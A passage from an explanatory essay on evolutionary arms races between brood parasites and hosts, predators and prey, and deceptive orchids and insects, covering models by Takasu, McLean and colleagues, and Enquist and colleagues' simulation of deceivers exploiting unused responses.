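The mixture is stable. If rejecters became more common than this, parasites would decline further, acceptors would do better, and their numbers would recover.

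The proportions of acceptors and rejecters depend on the size of the host population. Suppose that, at the threshold density, the parasites need 200 acceptor nests to replace themselves each year. A population of 400 host pairs would settle with half its pairs accepting, and one of 2,000 with a tenth. In a population of fewer than 200 pairs, parasites would never become common enough for rejection to spread, and every host would accept. Rejecters can approach 100% of a very large population but never reach it, because the parasite would die out first.

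Defence may remain incomplete even if it never lowers a bird's fitness. Rejecters then have the advantage as long as any parasites remain, so they spread until the parasite goes extinct. After that, it makes no difference whether a bird would reject, and which type eventually takes over depends on chance.

Takasu uses the model to argue against evolutionary lag. Davies and Brooke had estimated that rejection would take several thousand years to spread, assuming constant parasitism. In Takasu's model it takes less than several hundred years. He concludes that most cuckoos and their hosts should be close to equilibrium, unless their numbers or the parasitism rate are visibly changing.

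Reed warblers fit only part of the model. Acceptors and rejecters can coexist stably only if parasitism stays at the critical rate, where both do equally well. The rate in Britain is 6%, far below the 19% calculated for mimetic eggs. Either warblers make fewer mistakes than Davies and his colleagues assumed, or something other than rejection keeps cuckoos scarce. If something else does, nearly all warblers should accept mimetic eggs, and they do.

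The model also leaves out movement between areas. Birds from places without parasites could bring acceptance into places where rejection would be beneficial, keeping the defence below the level that would be best there. Takasu also assumes that behaviour is fixed and inherited, but argues that flexible hosts would reach a similar balance because they too benefit from accepting when parasites are rare.

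In his model of a parasite with many hosts, each host has a threshold parasite density above which rejection is an advantage. This threshold is low if parasitism does the host great harm or rejection does it little harm. Suppose three hosts have thresholds of 5, 10 and 20 parasites per square kilometre, and the density starts at 30. Rejection spreads in all three hosts and the parasites decline. Once their density falls below 20, rejection becomes a disadvantage in the third host and disappears again. If the density settles at 10, the first host consists only of rejecters, the second is mixed, and the third consists only of acceptors.

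Unlike cowbirds, each gens of the common cuckoo depends mainly on one host, so the first model applies separately to each pair of gens and host. The share of rejecters can then take any value, depending on how numerous the host is, which would explain why so many cuckoo hosts have intermediate rejection rates.

Takasu proposes a way to distinguish his equilibrium explanation from lag. If hosts accept eggs because the right mutation has not appeared, a host's defence should be unrelated to its threshold, whereas at equilibrium hosts with lower thresholds should be better defended. Cowbird hosts that reject eggs tend to be large, which he sees as a hint of the equilibrium pattern because large birds may lose less by removing an egg. But large birds might also evolve ejection sooner, as Rothstein suggested, so body size can't distinguish the two explanations. A proper test needs measurements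 of host numbers and of what hosts lose by rejecting eggs, and Takasu says the existing data are insufficient.

A comparison by Davies seems to count against equilibrium. Among common cuckoo hosts, how often a species rejects non-mimetic eggs is unrelated to how often cuckoos parasitise it or how easily it can remove an egg. The first result is a smaller problem for Takasu's model than it seems, because at equilibrium the parasitism rate reflects each host's costs, and the share of rejecters depends largely on the size of the host population. The second result is harder to reconcile with the model, although removal is only one part of the cost.

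### Learning the wrong egg

Experiments show that many host birds learn what their own eggs look like, probably from their first clutch, in a process similar to the imprinting by which young geese learn to follow their mother. A bird that learns from a parasitised clutch may come to treat the parasite's egg as its own, an error biologists call misimprinting.

Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1992), in *Rejection of cuckoo eggs in relation to host age*, studied egg rejection by great reed warblers in central Japan. The warblers accepted 26 cuckoo eggs and rejected 39. Many yearlings keep some juvenile tail feathers, which the researchers used to estimate the age of the females they caught. Of 19 females with juvenile feathers, 13 accepted the cuckoo's egg, compared with 9 of 30 without them. The rejection rate also changed over the breeding season, from 87% early on, when mostly older females nest,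 to 30% in the middle, when more young females start.

Young birds are easily deceived, but learning faster could lead them to reject their own eggs. The eggs in one clutch vary, so a female that memorised her first egg and rejected anything different might throw out her own third or fourth. She can avoid this by watching the whole clutch before she settles on what her eggs look like, but she then risks including a cuckoo's.

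Lotem and colleagues argue that slow learning is the better strategy when parasitism is below about 20%, as it is for most cuckoo hosts, because most young females will have an unparasitised first clutch. Cowbird hosts often face heavier parasitism and parasitic eggs that look quite unlike their own. Some of them seem to learn from the first egg, and even yearlings can reject foreign eggs.

In *Constraints on egg discrimination and cuckoo–host co-evolution* (1995), Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi tested the role of learning. In some nests they replaced each egg with one painted brown soon after the female laid it, so she had little chance to see her own. In others they let her lay normally and replaced only one egg, usually on the day she completed the clutch. In a second experiment they compared females in their first nest of the season with females that had already incubated their own eggs in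 an earlier nest. Both experiments indicated that seeing its own eggs changes how a bird later responds to foreign ones. They also found that eggs varied more within the clutches of younger females, so these females have more to lose from being strict about which eggs they accept.

The same study provides evidence against a simple form of lag, in which the population is a mixture of genetic acceptors and rejecters and rejection is still spreading. In that case, many birds should accept any egg, but 94% of the warblers could reject an egg that looked very different from their own. Some of these birds accepted eggs that were harder to tell from their own.

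The warblers' history complicates the finding. No one had seen cuckoos in the area 30 years earlier, and the cuckoos' eggs still seemed to be changing from a match for a previous host's eggs. Lotem and colleagues think the warblers either kept their defence from an earlier contest or acquired it from birds that moved in from elsewhere. They expect lag where cuckoos and hosts have met recently, and do not claim that every host is at equilibrium.

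The harm from misimprinting depends on how long it lasts. If it were permanent, a female parasitised in her first year would accept similar cuckoo eggs for life. Ruiz-Raya and Soler report later evidence that birds update what they recognise as their own eggs at each breeding attempt, which would let some of them recover. Misimprinting would then explain some acceptance by young birds, but less by older ones. It also cannot explain why experienced females in some species accept obvious foreign eggs even though their first clutches were unparasitised. The consequences can be much worse when hosts learn to recognise chicks in the same way.

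### Parasites that punish

Zahavi proposed in 1979 that parasites punish hosts that reject their eggs, an idea now known as the mafia hypothesis. A parasite returns to the nest where it laid and, if its egg is gone, destroys the host's eggs or young, so the host may do better to accept the parasite's egg.

Experiments on magpies and great spotted cuckoos in Spain support this explanation. A magpie can raise some of its own chicks beside a cuckoo chick, so it can lose young if its nest is attacked. Manuel Soler and colleagues reported in 1995 that the cuckoos attack nests from which their eggs have disappeared. According to Ruiz-Raya and Soler, magpies whose nests have been attacked in this way are more likely to accept cuckoo eggs when they are parasitised again.

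Hoover and Robinson (2007), in *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, tested brown-headed cowbirds and their host, the prothonotary warbler, in the swamp forests of southern Illinois. The warbler accepts cowbird eggs and nests readily in boxes, which the researchers mounted on greased poles to keep out other predators. Nearly all of the nests succeeded when the researchers left the cowbird eggs in place. When they removed cowbird eggs from 50 nests in 2002, only 60% succeeded. Over the next four years, they varied both whether they removed the eggs and whether cowbirds could enter the boxes.

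| Cowbird egg | Cowbirds could enter | Nests | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by researchers | Yes | 46 | 56% |
| None laid | Yes | 72 | 20% |
| Left in the nest | Yes | 32 | 6% |
| Removed by researchers | Not after incubation began | 16 | 0% |
| None laid | Never | 16 | 0% |

Nests from which the researchers had removed the cowbird egg produced 60% fewer warbler young than nests where they had left it. The cowbirds apparently benefited from attacking nests. Of 20 female warblers that nested again after an attack, 85% had a cowbird egg in the new nest, compared with 36% of other nests at the time.

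Hoover and Robinson inferred that cowbirds caused the nest failures because no nest failed when cowbirds were shut out, but they did not see it happen. Their evidence is strong, but it comes from nest boxes, which cowbirds can find and revisit more easily than the hidden, short-lived nests of most hosts. They also followed only one nesting attempt per pair, so they could not show that acceptance gives a warbler more young over a whole season. *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis* (2022) found no sign of retaliation when researchers removed cowbird eggs from the nests of dark-eyed juncos. Retaliation may therefore be limited to some hosts or places.

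The attacks on nests without cowbird eggs suggest a second motive, which biologists call farming. A cowbird that finds a nest too late to lay in it can destroy it, so that the host nests again and the cowbird gets another chance. Farming also harms hosts, but it gives them no reason to accept cowbird eggs, because the attack comes before there is a cowbird egg to reject.

Retaliation also has to benefit the parasite. Critics of Zahavi objected that destroying a nest takes effort and does nothing for an egg that is already gone. *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* argues that retaliation benefits the parasite's next egg, if the host has learned to accept parasitic eggs. Maria Abou Chakra led the work on this model. According to a Max Planck Society article about it, hosts must be able to learn and parasites must return to the same nests.

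Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen (2016), in *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance*, added farmers to the model. Suppose that a host starts with five eggs. It loses the equivalent of one when a parasite lays, one from raising the parasite's chick and one from having to nest again, and it can reject at no cost. The model then gives these payoffs:

| Host | Ordinary parasite | Farmer | Retaliator |
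|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Rejects, but accepts after punishment | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Always rejects | 4 | 3 | 0 |

While few parasites retaliate, hosts do best to reject first and accept only after punishment. Retaliation then spreads, because these hosts accept a retaliator's second egg. As it spreads, hosts begin to do better by accepting at once. When most hosts do so, retaliators gain nothing from their extra effort and decline, and hosts that reject first return. In the model, these cycles grow over time and never settle. The mafia hypothesis thus explains how acceptance can benefit hosts, but it need not produce a lasting equilibrium, and hosts may often lag behind the latest change in the parasites.

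The cycles occur only if rejection harms the host less than raising the parasite's chick does. If it harms the host more, hosts should accept, and retaliation disappears because parasites don't need to force them. The result also depends on parasites returning to the same host. In an earlier model, retaliators were no more likely than other parasites to revisit a host, and the best strategy for hosts was always to reject.

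The mafia hypothesis explains little about why hosts of the common cuckoo accept its eggs. A threat of punishment deters rejection only if a host that accepts the egg can still raise some of its own young, and a reed warbler that accepts a cuckoo's egg raises none from that nest. If it rejects the egg and the cuckoo destroys the clutch, it also raises none, but it can nest again sooner and may escape parasitism the next time. Davies makes this objection, and Hoover and Robinson accept that it applies to the few cowbird hosts that usually lose all or nearly all of their young. The eastern phoebe's losses are close to that level, so the threat of punishment is unlikely to explain why it keeps the egg.

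## The case for unequal selection: life against dinner, and rare enemies

When a host throws out a cuckoo's egg, the cuckoo loses that offspring. But many nests never receive a cuckoo's egg, and hosts there lose nothing by keeping every egg. Selection may therefore be much stronger on the parasite than on the host. If so, hosts' defences may stay incomplete because parasites adapt to each new defence faster than hosts adapt to each new deception.

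### Two principles that favour opposite sides

Dawkins and Krebs argued that a lineage under strong selection may out-evolve one under weak selection. When a fox chases a rabbit, the rabbit dies if it loses, but the fox only misses a meal. They called this the life-dinner principle. It suggests that prey should be ahead in the arms race, with defences that are better than their predators' means of attack. They accepted that a fox that keeps failing will starve, but it may breed before then.

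In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins described the rare-enemy effect, in which selection for a defence is weak when few individuals ever meet the enemy. Prey usually outnumber their predators, often by a wide margin. A fox has to hunt regularly, while a given rabbit may seldom face a fox. Better hunting therefore helps nearly every fox, but better escape helps only the few rabbits that a fox attacks. This effect favours the predator, opposing the life-dinner principle, which favours the prey.

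One of Dawkins's examples was slave-making ants, which raid other ants' nests and carry off the young to work for them. *Arms Races and Manipulation, Part II* (2006), a lay reader's notes on Dawkins's book, explains that the raids are too infrequent to select strongly for a defence. Captured workers also leave no offspring, so a worker that refused to work could not pass that trait on.

Predators' success rates mostly seem to support the life-dinner principle. *Predation Under Heat Stress* lists rates of 29% for lions, 28% for leopards, 5% for grey reef sharks and 2.5% for assassin bugs, and interprets most cases as confirming the principle. Exceptions include a spider that catches ants in 85% of attacks and diving beetles that succeed in 72–100%.

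These figures are weak evidence about selection, because a success rate also depends on which prey a predator chooses to attack and how soon it gives up. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, cite contrary evidence from food-web studies, which find that the traits animals use to get food typically evolve much faster than the traits that make them vulnerable to being eaten.

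### Why both principles favour the cuckoo

The life-dinner principle and the rare-enemy effect both favour the cuckoo over its host, because the cuckoo risks its life in the contest and is also the rare enemy. Frozen Evolution's *Life-dinner principle* points out that a parasite that loses to its host generally dies, while a host that loses usually suffers only some reduction in fitness. A reed warbler that raises a cuckoo, for example, loses one brood and may breed again.

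Every cuckoo alive descends from cuckoos that each deceived a host, whereas many of a reed warbler's ancestors never met a cuckoo. If cuckoos parasitise 6% of nests, a warbler that nests twice in its life has an 88% chance of never having a cuckoo's egg in its nest.

Davies's figures for the reed warbler give a rough idea of how unequal selection is. Let *r* be the share of nests that cuckoos parasitise and *q* the share of cuckoo eggs that warblers accept. A cuckoo's success is proportional to *q*. A warbler gets four eggs from a clean nest and saves 2.5 from a parasitised one if it rejects the cuckoo's egg, so its average success is:

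4(1 − *r*) + 2.5*r*(1 − *q*)

Warblers that had seen no cuckoo accepted 81% of real cuckoo eggs. If that figure fell by one percentage point, cuckoos would lose about 1.2% of their success, while warblers, with 6% of nests parasitised, would gain only 0.04%. Selection is therefore about 30 times as strong on cuckoos as on warblers, and would be equal only if cuckoos parasitised about 72% of nests. Warblers also reject some of their own eggs by mistake, and counting those losses would make the difference larger.

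How fast a species evolves depends on its heritable variation as well as the strength of selection. If each female cuckoo lays eight eggs and 6% of warbler nests are parasitised, there are about 130 warbler nests for every female cuckoo, so warblers produce far more new mutations. A new variant's chance of surviving its first generations is proportional to its advantage, so useful variants become established at a rate that depends on population size multiplied by advantage. The warblers' 130-fold advantage in numbers would more than make up for selection that is 30 times weaker.

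Whether unequal selection puts the cuckoo ahead depends on where the variation comes from. The host need not fall behind if both sides have to wait for new mutations of similar effect. But if both already carry useful variants, the cuckoo's will spread much faster because selection on them is stronger.

### Weighing the two principles in a model

McLean and colleagues built two models of predators and prey to find out when each principle prevails. The simpler one measures fitness as expected lifespan. The numbers of animals stay constant, since the offspring of a living animal replaces each one that dies, and an animal that lives longer has more chances to fill these vacancies with its young. The model uses these quantities:

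- *N*ₓ and *N*ᵧ are the numbers of prey and predators.
- *a* is the number of attacks each predator makes per unit of time.
- *p* is the share of attacks that kill the prey.
- *μ*ₓ and *μ*ᵧ are the baseline death rates of prey and predators, from causes that have nothing to do with the outcome of attacks.
- *b* is the predators' sensitivity to starvation. A high value means that they soon die if they catch too little.

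Each prey animal faces *aN*ᵧ/*N*ₓ attacks per unit of time, and a share *p* of them are fatal. Each predator makes *ap* kills per unit of time, and its risk of starving is *b*/(*ap*), which rises steeply as kills become scarce. Expected lifespan, *W*, is one divided by the total death rate:

- prey: *W*ₓ = 1 / (*μ*ₓ + *apN*ᵧ/*N*ₓ)
- predators: *W*ᵧ = 1 / (*μ*ᵧ + *b*/(*ap*))

McLean and colleagues define the strength of selection, *S*, as the proportional gain in lifespan for a small change in *p* in the animal's favour. Prey gain when *p* falls and predators gain when it rises. Differentiating the two lifespans gives:

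- prey: *S*ₓ = *aN*ᵧ / (*μ*ₓ*N*ₓ + *apN*ᵧ)
- predators: *S*ᵧ = *b* / (*bp* + *μ*ᵧ*ap*²)

Selection is stronger on prey when *S*ₓ is greater than *S*ᵧ. Multiplying out the fractions gives:

*aN*ᵧ(*bp* + *μ*ᵧ*ap*²) > *b*(*μ*ₓ*N*ₓ + *apN*ᵧ)

The term *abpN*ᵧ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves *a*²*p*²*μ*ᵧ*N*ᵧ > *bμ*ₓ*N*ₓ, or:

*b* < (*ap*)² × (*N*ᵧ/*N*ₓ) × (*μ*ᵧ/*μ*ₓ)

The life-dinner principle therefore holds only when predators can survive enough failures, and the number required depends on the other quantities. It holds most easily when predators are common relative to prey, but in nature predators are usually rarer than their prey.

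*S*ₓ is the share of prey deaths that predators cause, and *S*ᵧ is the share of predator deaths that starvation causes, each divided by *p*. Selection is therefore stronger on whichever side owes a larger share of its deaths to losing these encounters.

Suppose each predator makes one attack per unit of time (*a* = 1), half of attacks succeed (*p* = 0.5), *b* is 0.1 and both baseline death rates are 1. Starvation then causes 17% of predator deaths regardless of the number of prey, so only selection on prey changes with that number.

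| Prey per predator | Share of prey deaths due to predators | Selection on prey | Selection on predators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2.5 | 17% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.01 | 0.33 |

A value of 0.67 means that if *p* falls by one percentage point, prey live about 0.67% longer. At equal numbers, selection is twice as strong on prey as on predators, as the life-dinner principle suggests. Selection is equally strong on both at 2.5 prey per predator, and at 100 prey per predator it is about 33 times as strong on predators. At that ratio, selection would be stronger on prey only if *b* were below 0.0025, meaning that starvation caused fewer than one in 200 predator deaths.

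Predators are also under strong pressure to improve when their attacks often fail. In this example, if only 10% of attacks succeed, starvation causes half of predator deaths. Selection is then stronger on predators even when there is only one prey animal for each of them.

In the special case where both baseline death rates are zero, all prey die in attacks and all predators die of starvation. Selection is then 1/*p* on both sides, regardless of the ratio of prey to predators or the value of *b*. Predators' sensitivity to starvation, *b*, does not matter because predators with a low *b* already live long, so they need a large increase in lifespan to gain the same proportion, and the two effects cancel.

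### Why the race can settle with one side ahead

The lifespan model gives the strength of selection at one moment. McLean and colleagues' other model follows the evolution of running speed in both species. Speeds are normally distributed with a variance of 1, around a mean of *x̄* in prey and *ȳ* in predators. The faster animal wins each encounter, so predators succeed in half of attacks when the means are equal, and more often when *ȳ* is higher.

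A small change in either mean alters *p* by the same amount:

[1 / (2√π)] × *e*^(−(*x̄* − *ȳ*)²/4)

A small gain in speed has the largest effect when the two species are equally fast, and the effect shrinks as either pulls ahead. If predators lead by 3 units, they win 98% of encounters, and the same gain has only about a tenth of the effect it has in an even race. Selection for speed therefore weakens on the slower species as well as on the faster one. A slightly faster rabbit gains little if nearly every fox can still catch it, and its lifespan depends mostly on how long it goes without meeting one.

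Both species may go on getting faster in this model, but the gap between them often becomes constant. The formulas from the lifespan model suggest why. As predators become more successful, fewer starve, and selection on them falls faster than selection on prey. With the values in the table, selection on the two species is equal when 32% of attacks succeed with one prey animal per predator, or 50% with 2.5. The balance can differ in the running-speed model, because that model measures evolution in absolute time and the two species may have different generation times. McLean and colleagues found that the species with the shorter generations was not always ahead.

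With ten prey per predator, the same formulas make selection equal only when every attack succeeds. If prey are even more numerous, selection is stronger on predators at every success rate. The running-speed model therefore has outcomes in which almost every attack succeeds, but none in which almost every attack fails. Predators that almost always fail are under strong selection to improve. If attacks are rare, prey may be under little selection even when they almost always lose, so a species can remain nearly defenceless against a rare enemy over a long arms race.

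Both models leave out the disadvantages of the traits. A faster rabbit may need more food or have fewer young, and if these disadvantages differ between the two species, they could change which side is ahead. The models also fix the numbers of predators and prey, although real predators that keep failing would become scarcer. They include only one species on each side and treat every prey animal as equally likely to be attacked. In nature, predators may pick out the old, sick or inexperienced, and some of the prey they kill would have died before breeding anyway. Such deaths select only weakly for better escape.

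### Dangerous prey and abandoned attacks

Edmund Brodie Jr. and Edmund Brodie III argued in 1999 that predators and prey are unlikely to coevolve in an arms race unless the prey are dangerous. A predator that risks only a meal may be under too little selection to evolve in response to improvements in its prey, but a poisonous animal can kill a predator that attacks it.

Their argument fits the newts of western North America and the garter snakes that eat them. The newts carry tetrodotoxin, a poison that disables nerves and muscles by binding to sodium channels, the pores these tissues use to send electrical signals. Some snakes have channels that resist it. Queller and Strassmann (2018), in *Evolutionary Conflict*, report that newts produce more toxin where the snakes have evolved resistance. But Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, note that levels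 of toxin and resistance don't match in some populations, which may mean that the arms race there has begun to reverse.

A poisonous newt makes selection more equal by raising the stakes for the snake, which otherwise has less to lose than the newt. Danger has the opposite effect between cuckoos and their hosts. The cuckoo already has more to lose than its host, so a great reed warbler that kills cuckoos makes selection even less equal.

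The Brodies also pointed out that strong selection can use up heritable variation. If nearly all prey already carry the best available variants, they will evolve slowly even if a better defence would help them greatly. By the same reasoning, a cuckoo population under strong selection could run short of variation while its hosts still have plenty.

In 2020, Rosalind Humphreys and Graeme Ruxton proposed another explanation for predators' low success rates. A predator may be injured or killed when it attacks, so it may do better to break off when an attack starts to look dangerous. They called this the dicey dinner principle. Many attacks would then fail even if prey were no better at escaping than predators were at catching them.

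McLean and colleagues argue that this explanation is stronger because predators are rare. If there are 100 prey per predator, a predator makes 100 attacks in the time an average prey animal faces one. If each attack carried a 1% risk of serious injury, the predator would have a 63% chance of being seriously injured at least once in those 100 attacks. It should therefore accept less risk in each attack than its prey does.

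The ecologist Peter Abrams criticised the arms race analogy more generally in 1986. Better defence can increase the number of prey, so predators meet them more often. Predators may then catch as many as before, even though more of their attacks fail, and so have no need to improve. Queller and Strassmann give the reverse example, in which a more effective predator reduces the number of prey. If predators and prey then meet less often, prey may no longer need a better defence. An improvement on one side therefore need not produce a response on the other.

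Takasu's model of cuckoos and hosts contains a similar feedback, since rejection by hosts makes cuckoos scarcer. Cuckoos may therefore be rare partly because hosts defend themselves, so it is misleading to treat rarity as a fixed cause of weak defence.

### How much rarity explains about hosts

A defence spreads more slowly when the enemy is rare, but rarity does not stop it from spreading unless the defence also has some disadvantage. Britton (2009), in *Evolution in a host-parasite system*, shows this with a model of brood parasites and hosts. He distinguishes losses that a host suffers only when a parasite is present from losses that it suffers anyway, such as when it throws out one of its own eggs from an unparasitised nest.

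A defence that does no harm in unparasitised nests is worth having against any parasite, however rare. Any other defence is worth having only above a critical parasitism rate, which is 19% for reed warblers faced with mimetic eggs. The rare-enemy effect therefore overlaps with the explanations based on lag and equilibrium, since a host may lack a defence against a rare parasite either because the defence is still spreading or because parasitism is below the critical rate. Britton uses the same reasoning to explain why hosts that already reject eggs might accept cuckoo chicks, which they seldom meet.

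Unequal selection helps explain how quickly the parasite responds. A host may evolve to reject eggs that look foreign, but the parasite may then evolve eggs that look more like the host's. If the parasite responds quickly enough, the host may never evolve a complete defence, even though each improvement benefits it.

This explanation does not account for all hosts. Dunnocks accept cuckoo eggs even though cuckoos use them regularly and have not evolved a matching egg for them, so neither rarity nor a rapid response by the cuckoo can explain the acceptance. Eastern phoebes are even harder to explain, because cowbirds harm them so much that selection for rejection should be strong unless rejection itself greatly reduces their fitness.

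A simple version of the rare-enemy effect also predicts that the common cuckoo's more heavily parasitised hosts will reject more non-mimetic eggs, but Davies found no such relationship. However, present rates of parasitism may not reflect past selection, because a host that is rarely parasitised now may have evolved its defence when cuckoos were common.

Some hosts also win the arms race, including great-tailed grackles and the many cuckoo hosts that reject foreign eggs, so stronger selection on parasites evidently does not always keep them ahead of their hosts.

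### Male insects deceived by orchids

Some orchids deceive male insects into pollinating them by imitating females. *Osmophore Structure and Labellum Micromorphology in Ophrys speculum (Orchidaceae)* reports that this sexual deception has evolved in at least 22 orchid genera. The flower typically gives off a nearly perfect copy of the female's sex pheromone, and one of its petals looks and feels like her. Mating signals differ between insect species, so each orchid usually attracts males of only one species or a few closely related ones. *Plants, Pollinators and Pheromones* lists bees, wasps, fungus gnats and beetles among the insects deceived.

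In the European bee orchids, scent attracts the male, and then the look and feel of the flower lead him to try to mate with it. *Morphological Continua Make Poor Species* points out that the orchids have to deceive him twice, since he must pick up pollen at one flower and deliver it to another. They receive much less pollination than flowers that provide nectar, and less even than flowers that only appear to offer it.

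Selection on the orchid is especially strong because it must deceive a male twice to transfer its pollen. If each deception succeeds independently with probability *q*, the chance that he carries pollen from one flower to another is *q*². When *q* is 0.5, a fall of one percentage point reduces successful transfers by about 4%, twice the loss if one deception were enough. The orchid depends on deception for pollination, although a plant that fails one year may flower again in another.

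How strongly selection favours a defence in the insect depends on what a deceived male loses. A wasted visit may take little time and energy, in which case the life-dinner principle favours the orchid. The loss is larger if the male misses a chance to mate. Females may suffer too, because males that learn to avoid a patch of orchids may also miss any females there.

A more cautious male risks rejecting a real female. The threshold rule for egg rejection also applies here. Suppose that a missed mating reduces a male's reproductive success 50 times as much as a wasted visit, and that he meets flowers and females equally often. He should then avoid a signal only if a flower is more than 50 times as likely as a female to produce it. If he meets ten flowers for every female, the figure falls to five. Selection for a perceptual defence may therefore be weak where flowers are rare and stronger where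 they greatly outnumber females. In either case, good mimicry makes the defence harder to evolve because it leaves few differences between flowers and females for males to detect.

Males can also protect themselves by learning. *Multimodal Plant–Animal Communication* describes how pollinators may come to avoid unrewarding flowers, or the places where they grow, after unsuccessful visits. This may limit how common deceptive plants can become and where they can grow. Because a male can avoid many repeat visits by learning, he would gain less from an inborn ability to tell flowers from females. Whether selection favours such an ability depends on how much harm remains after males have learned. A male's first visit is the hardest to prevent through learning, because he has not yet had a chance to learn.

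Close inspection might not protect a male wasp from every orchid. *Sexual attraction with pollination during feeding behaviour* describes the Australian spider orchid *Caladenia robinsonii*, which attracts male wasps with a sexual scent from the tips of its sepals, the outer parts of the flower. Of the wasps that landed, 57% tried to mate with the sepal tips and 27% tried to feed at the base of the central petal, but the feeding behaviour is what transfers pollen. A wasp that discovered up close that the flower was not a female might therefore still pollinate it while looking for food. To avoid the flower altogether, he would have to resist its scent from a distance, and he relies on such scents to find a mate.

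## The case for unending exploitation: no recognition system is prepared for every stimulus

A male wasp that evolved to ignore one orchid's scent could still fall for another. His ancestors' encounters with the first orchid would have selected for a better response to its scent, but not necessarily to scents that no flower had yet produced. Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002), in *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution*, argue that contests between deceivers and deceived often have no stable end point, because when one side corrects a mistake, the other can find a new one to exploit.

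Enquist and colleagues criticise how biologists use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others do. Biologists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Enquist and colleagues accept that evolution can reach such an equilibrium in a game with few strategies and players who know what they are facing. They built a simple game to see what happens when there are many strategies and the players don't know what they are facing.

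### The Game of Presence

The game has an actor, which is either present or absent, and a reactor, which decides how much effort to make. The reactor could be a female bird deciding how much to invest in breeding, and the actor a male who may or may not be in the territory. If the actor is present and the reactor makes an effort *x*, then:

- the actor gains *x*
- the reactor gains *x* − *x*²

If the actor is absent, any effort is a loss to the reactor.

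The actor always benefits from more effort, but the reactor's gain rises and then falls as effort increases. The slope of the reactor's gain is 1 − 2*x*, which is zero at *x* = 0.5, so the reactor's best effort is 0.5 when the actor is present and zero when it is absent. This equilibrium is stable because selection would return any reactor population that moved away from it.

| Reactor's effort | Actor's gain | Reactor's gain |
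|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A little manipulation harms the reactor much less than it helps the actor. If the actor can raise the reactor's effort from 0.5 to 0.6, the actor gains 20% and the reactor loses only 4%, so selection against slight manipulation is weak in this game. A reed warbler with a cuckoo's egg differs because the best amount of effort for it to spend on the cuckoo is zero, and it loses its whole brood if it accepts the egg.

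### Letting the actor change its appearance

So far the reactor simply knows whether the actor is there. A real animal has to work this out from light, sound or scent, and the same actor looks different at different distances, from different angles and against different backgrounds. The actor's appearance can also evolve. Enquist and colleagues added this possibility in a computer simulation:

1. There is a fixed number of possible appearances. Each actor inherits one of them, and each reactor inherits a separate response, between 0 and 1, to every one.
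2. In each generation, all 100 actors meet all 100 reactors.
3. The next generation consists of 100 new actors and 100 new reactors. Individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to be parents.
4. In each population, 1% of the offspring are mutants. A mutant actor takes an appearance at random, while a mutant reactor changes its response to one appearance to a random value.

Each simulation ran for 15,000 generations, and the researchers averaged the reactors' effort over the last 10,000. They ran ten simulations for each number of appearances. At the start, all the actors looked alike and every reactor responded to any appearance with an effort of 0.5, so there was nothing to exploit.

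This equilibrium lasted only when the actors could use only one appearance. With two or more, the effort fluctuated and new appearances kept replacing old ones. The most common appearance changed about once every 70 to 250 generations. The more appearances the actors could use, the more effort they got from the reactors.

In another set of simulations, half of the appearances reduced the actor's payoff by 0.1. Actors still used these appearances a good deal, though they manipulated the reactors somewhat less overall. An actor benefits from switching to one of these appearances if it draws at least 0.1 more effort than an appearance that doesn't reduce the payoff.

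### How unused responses become exploitable

Selection can correct a reactor's response only to the appearances that actors are using, which leads to a repeating cycle:

1. Actors use a few appearances, and selection keeps the reactors' responses to these close to 0.5.
2. Responses to all the other appearances have no effect on a reactor's success. Mutations change them, and they drift up or down by chance.
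3. Some of them drift above 0.5.
4. A mutant actor happens to take an appearance that draws one of these strong responses. It does better than other actors, and its appearance spreads.
5. Reactors now lose by responding too strongly, so selection brings this response back towards 0.5.
6. By then, other responses have drifted, and another appearance can spread in the same way.

In a rough calculation with ten possible appearances, a reactor has a 0.1% chance of being born with a mutation in its response to any particular one. By a standard result in population genetics, variants that have no effect on fitness replace one another at the mutation rate, so the reactors' usual response to an unused appearance would change about once in 1,000 generations, or 15 times in one simulation. There is about one mutant actor per generation, so some actor tries each appearance roughly every ten generations.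 Actors are therefore likely to find an exploitable response soon after it arises.

More appearances also give actors a better chance of finding a very strong response. If drift has made the responses to *k* unused appearances completely random, the chance that at least one is above 0.5 is 1 − (1/2)*ᵏ*, and the strongest response averages *k*/(*k* + 1).

| Unused appearances | Chance that at least one draws more than 0.5 | Strongest response, on average |
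|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.80 |
| 9 | 99.8% | 0.90 |
| 99 | Almost 100% | 0.99 |

These figures overstate what actors can get in the simulation, because once actors find an appearance that draws a strong response, selection on the reactors starts to weaken that response. Enquist and colleagues report that actors typically did not use the most effective appearance available.

The design of the simulation probably adds to the effect. Every mutant actor can take on a new appearance, but a mutant reactor changes only one of its responses. With ten possible appearances, a tenth of the reactors' mutations affect the response that actors are currently exploiting. With 100, only a hundredth do, so reactors correct their mistakes more slowly.

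The small populations may also help the actors. Among 100 reactors, one variant often takes over by chance, so most reactors respond to an unused appearance in the same way. A much larger population with the same mutation rate would contain many different responses. Each actor meets every reactor, so it would get roughly the average response. If mutant responses fall evenly between 0 and 1, that average is close to 0.5, and drift would leave actors less to exploit.

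### Why no animal can store every correct response

The reactors in this simulation have what Enquist and colleagues call a look-up table, with a separate entry for each stimulus. An ideal reactor's table would have the right response in every entry. Enquist and colleagues give three reasons why no animal could evolve such a table.

The first problem with a table that lists a response to every possible stimulus is its size. Suppose an animal has 1,000 receptors, a modest number for a sense organ, and each is either on or off. They can form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns of stimulation, or about 1 followed by 301 zeros. Estimates of the storage capacity of the human brain range from 2³³ to 2⁵² bits. Even at the top of this range, with one bit per response, a table for 52 receptors would fill the brain. The table would have to be even larger if the right response depended on a sequence of stimuli.

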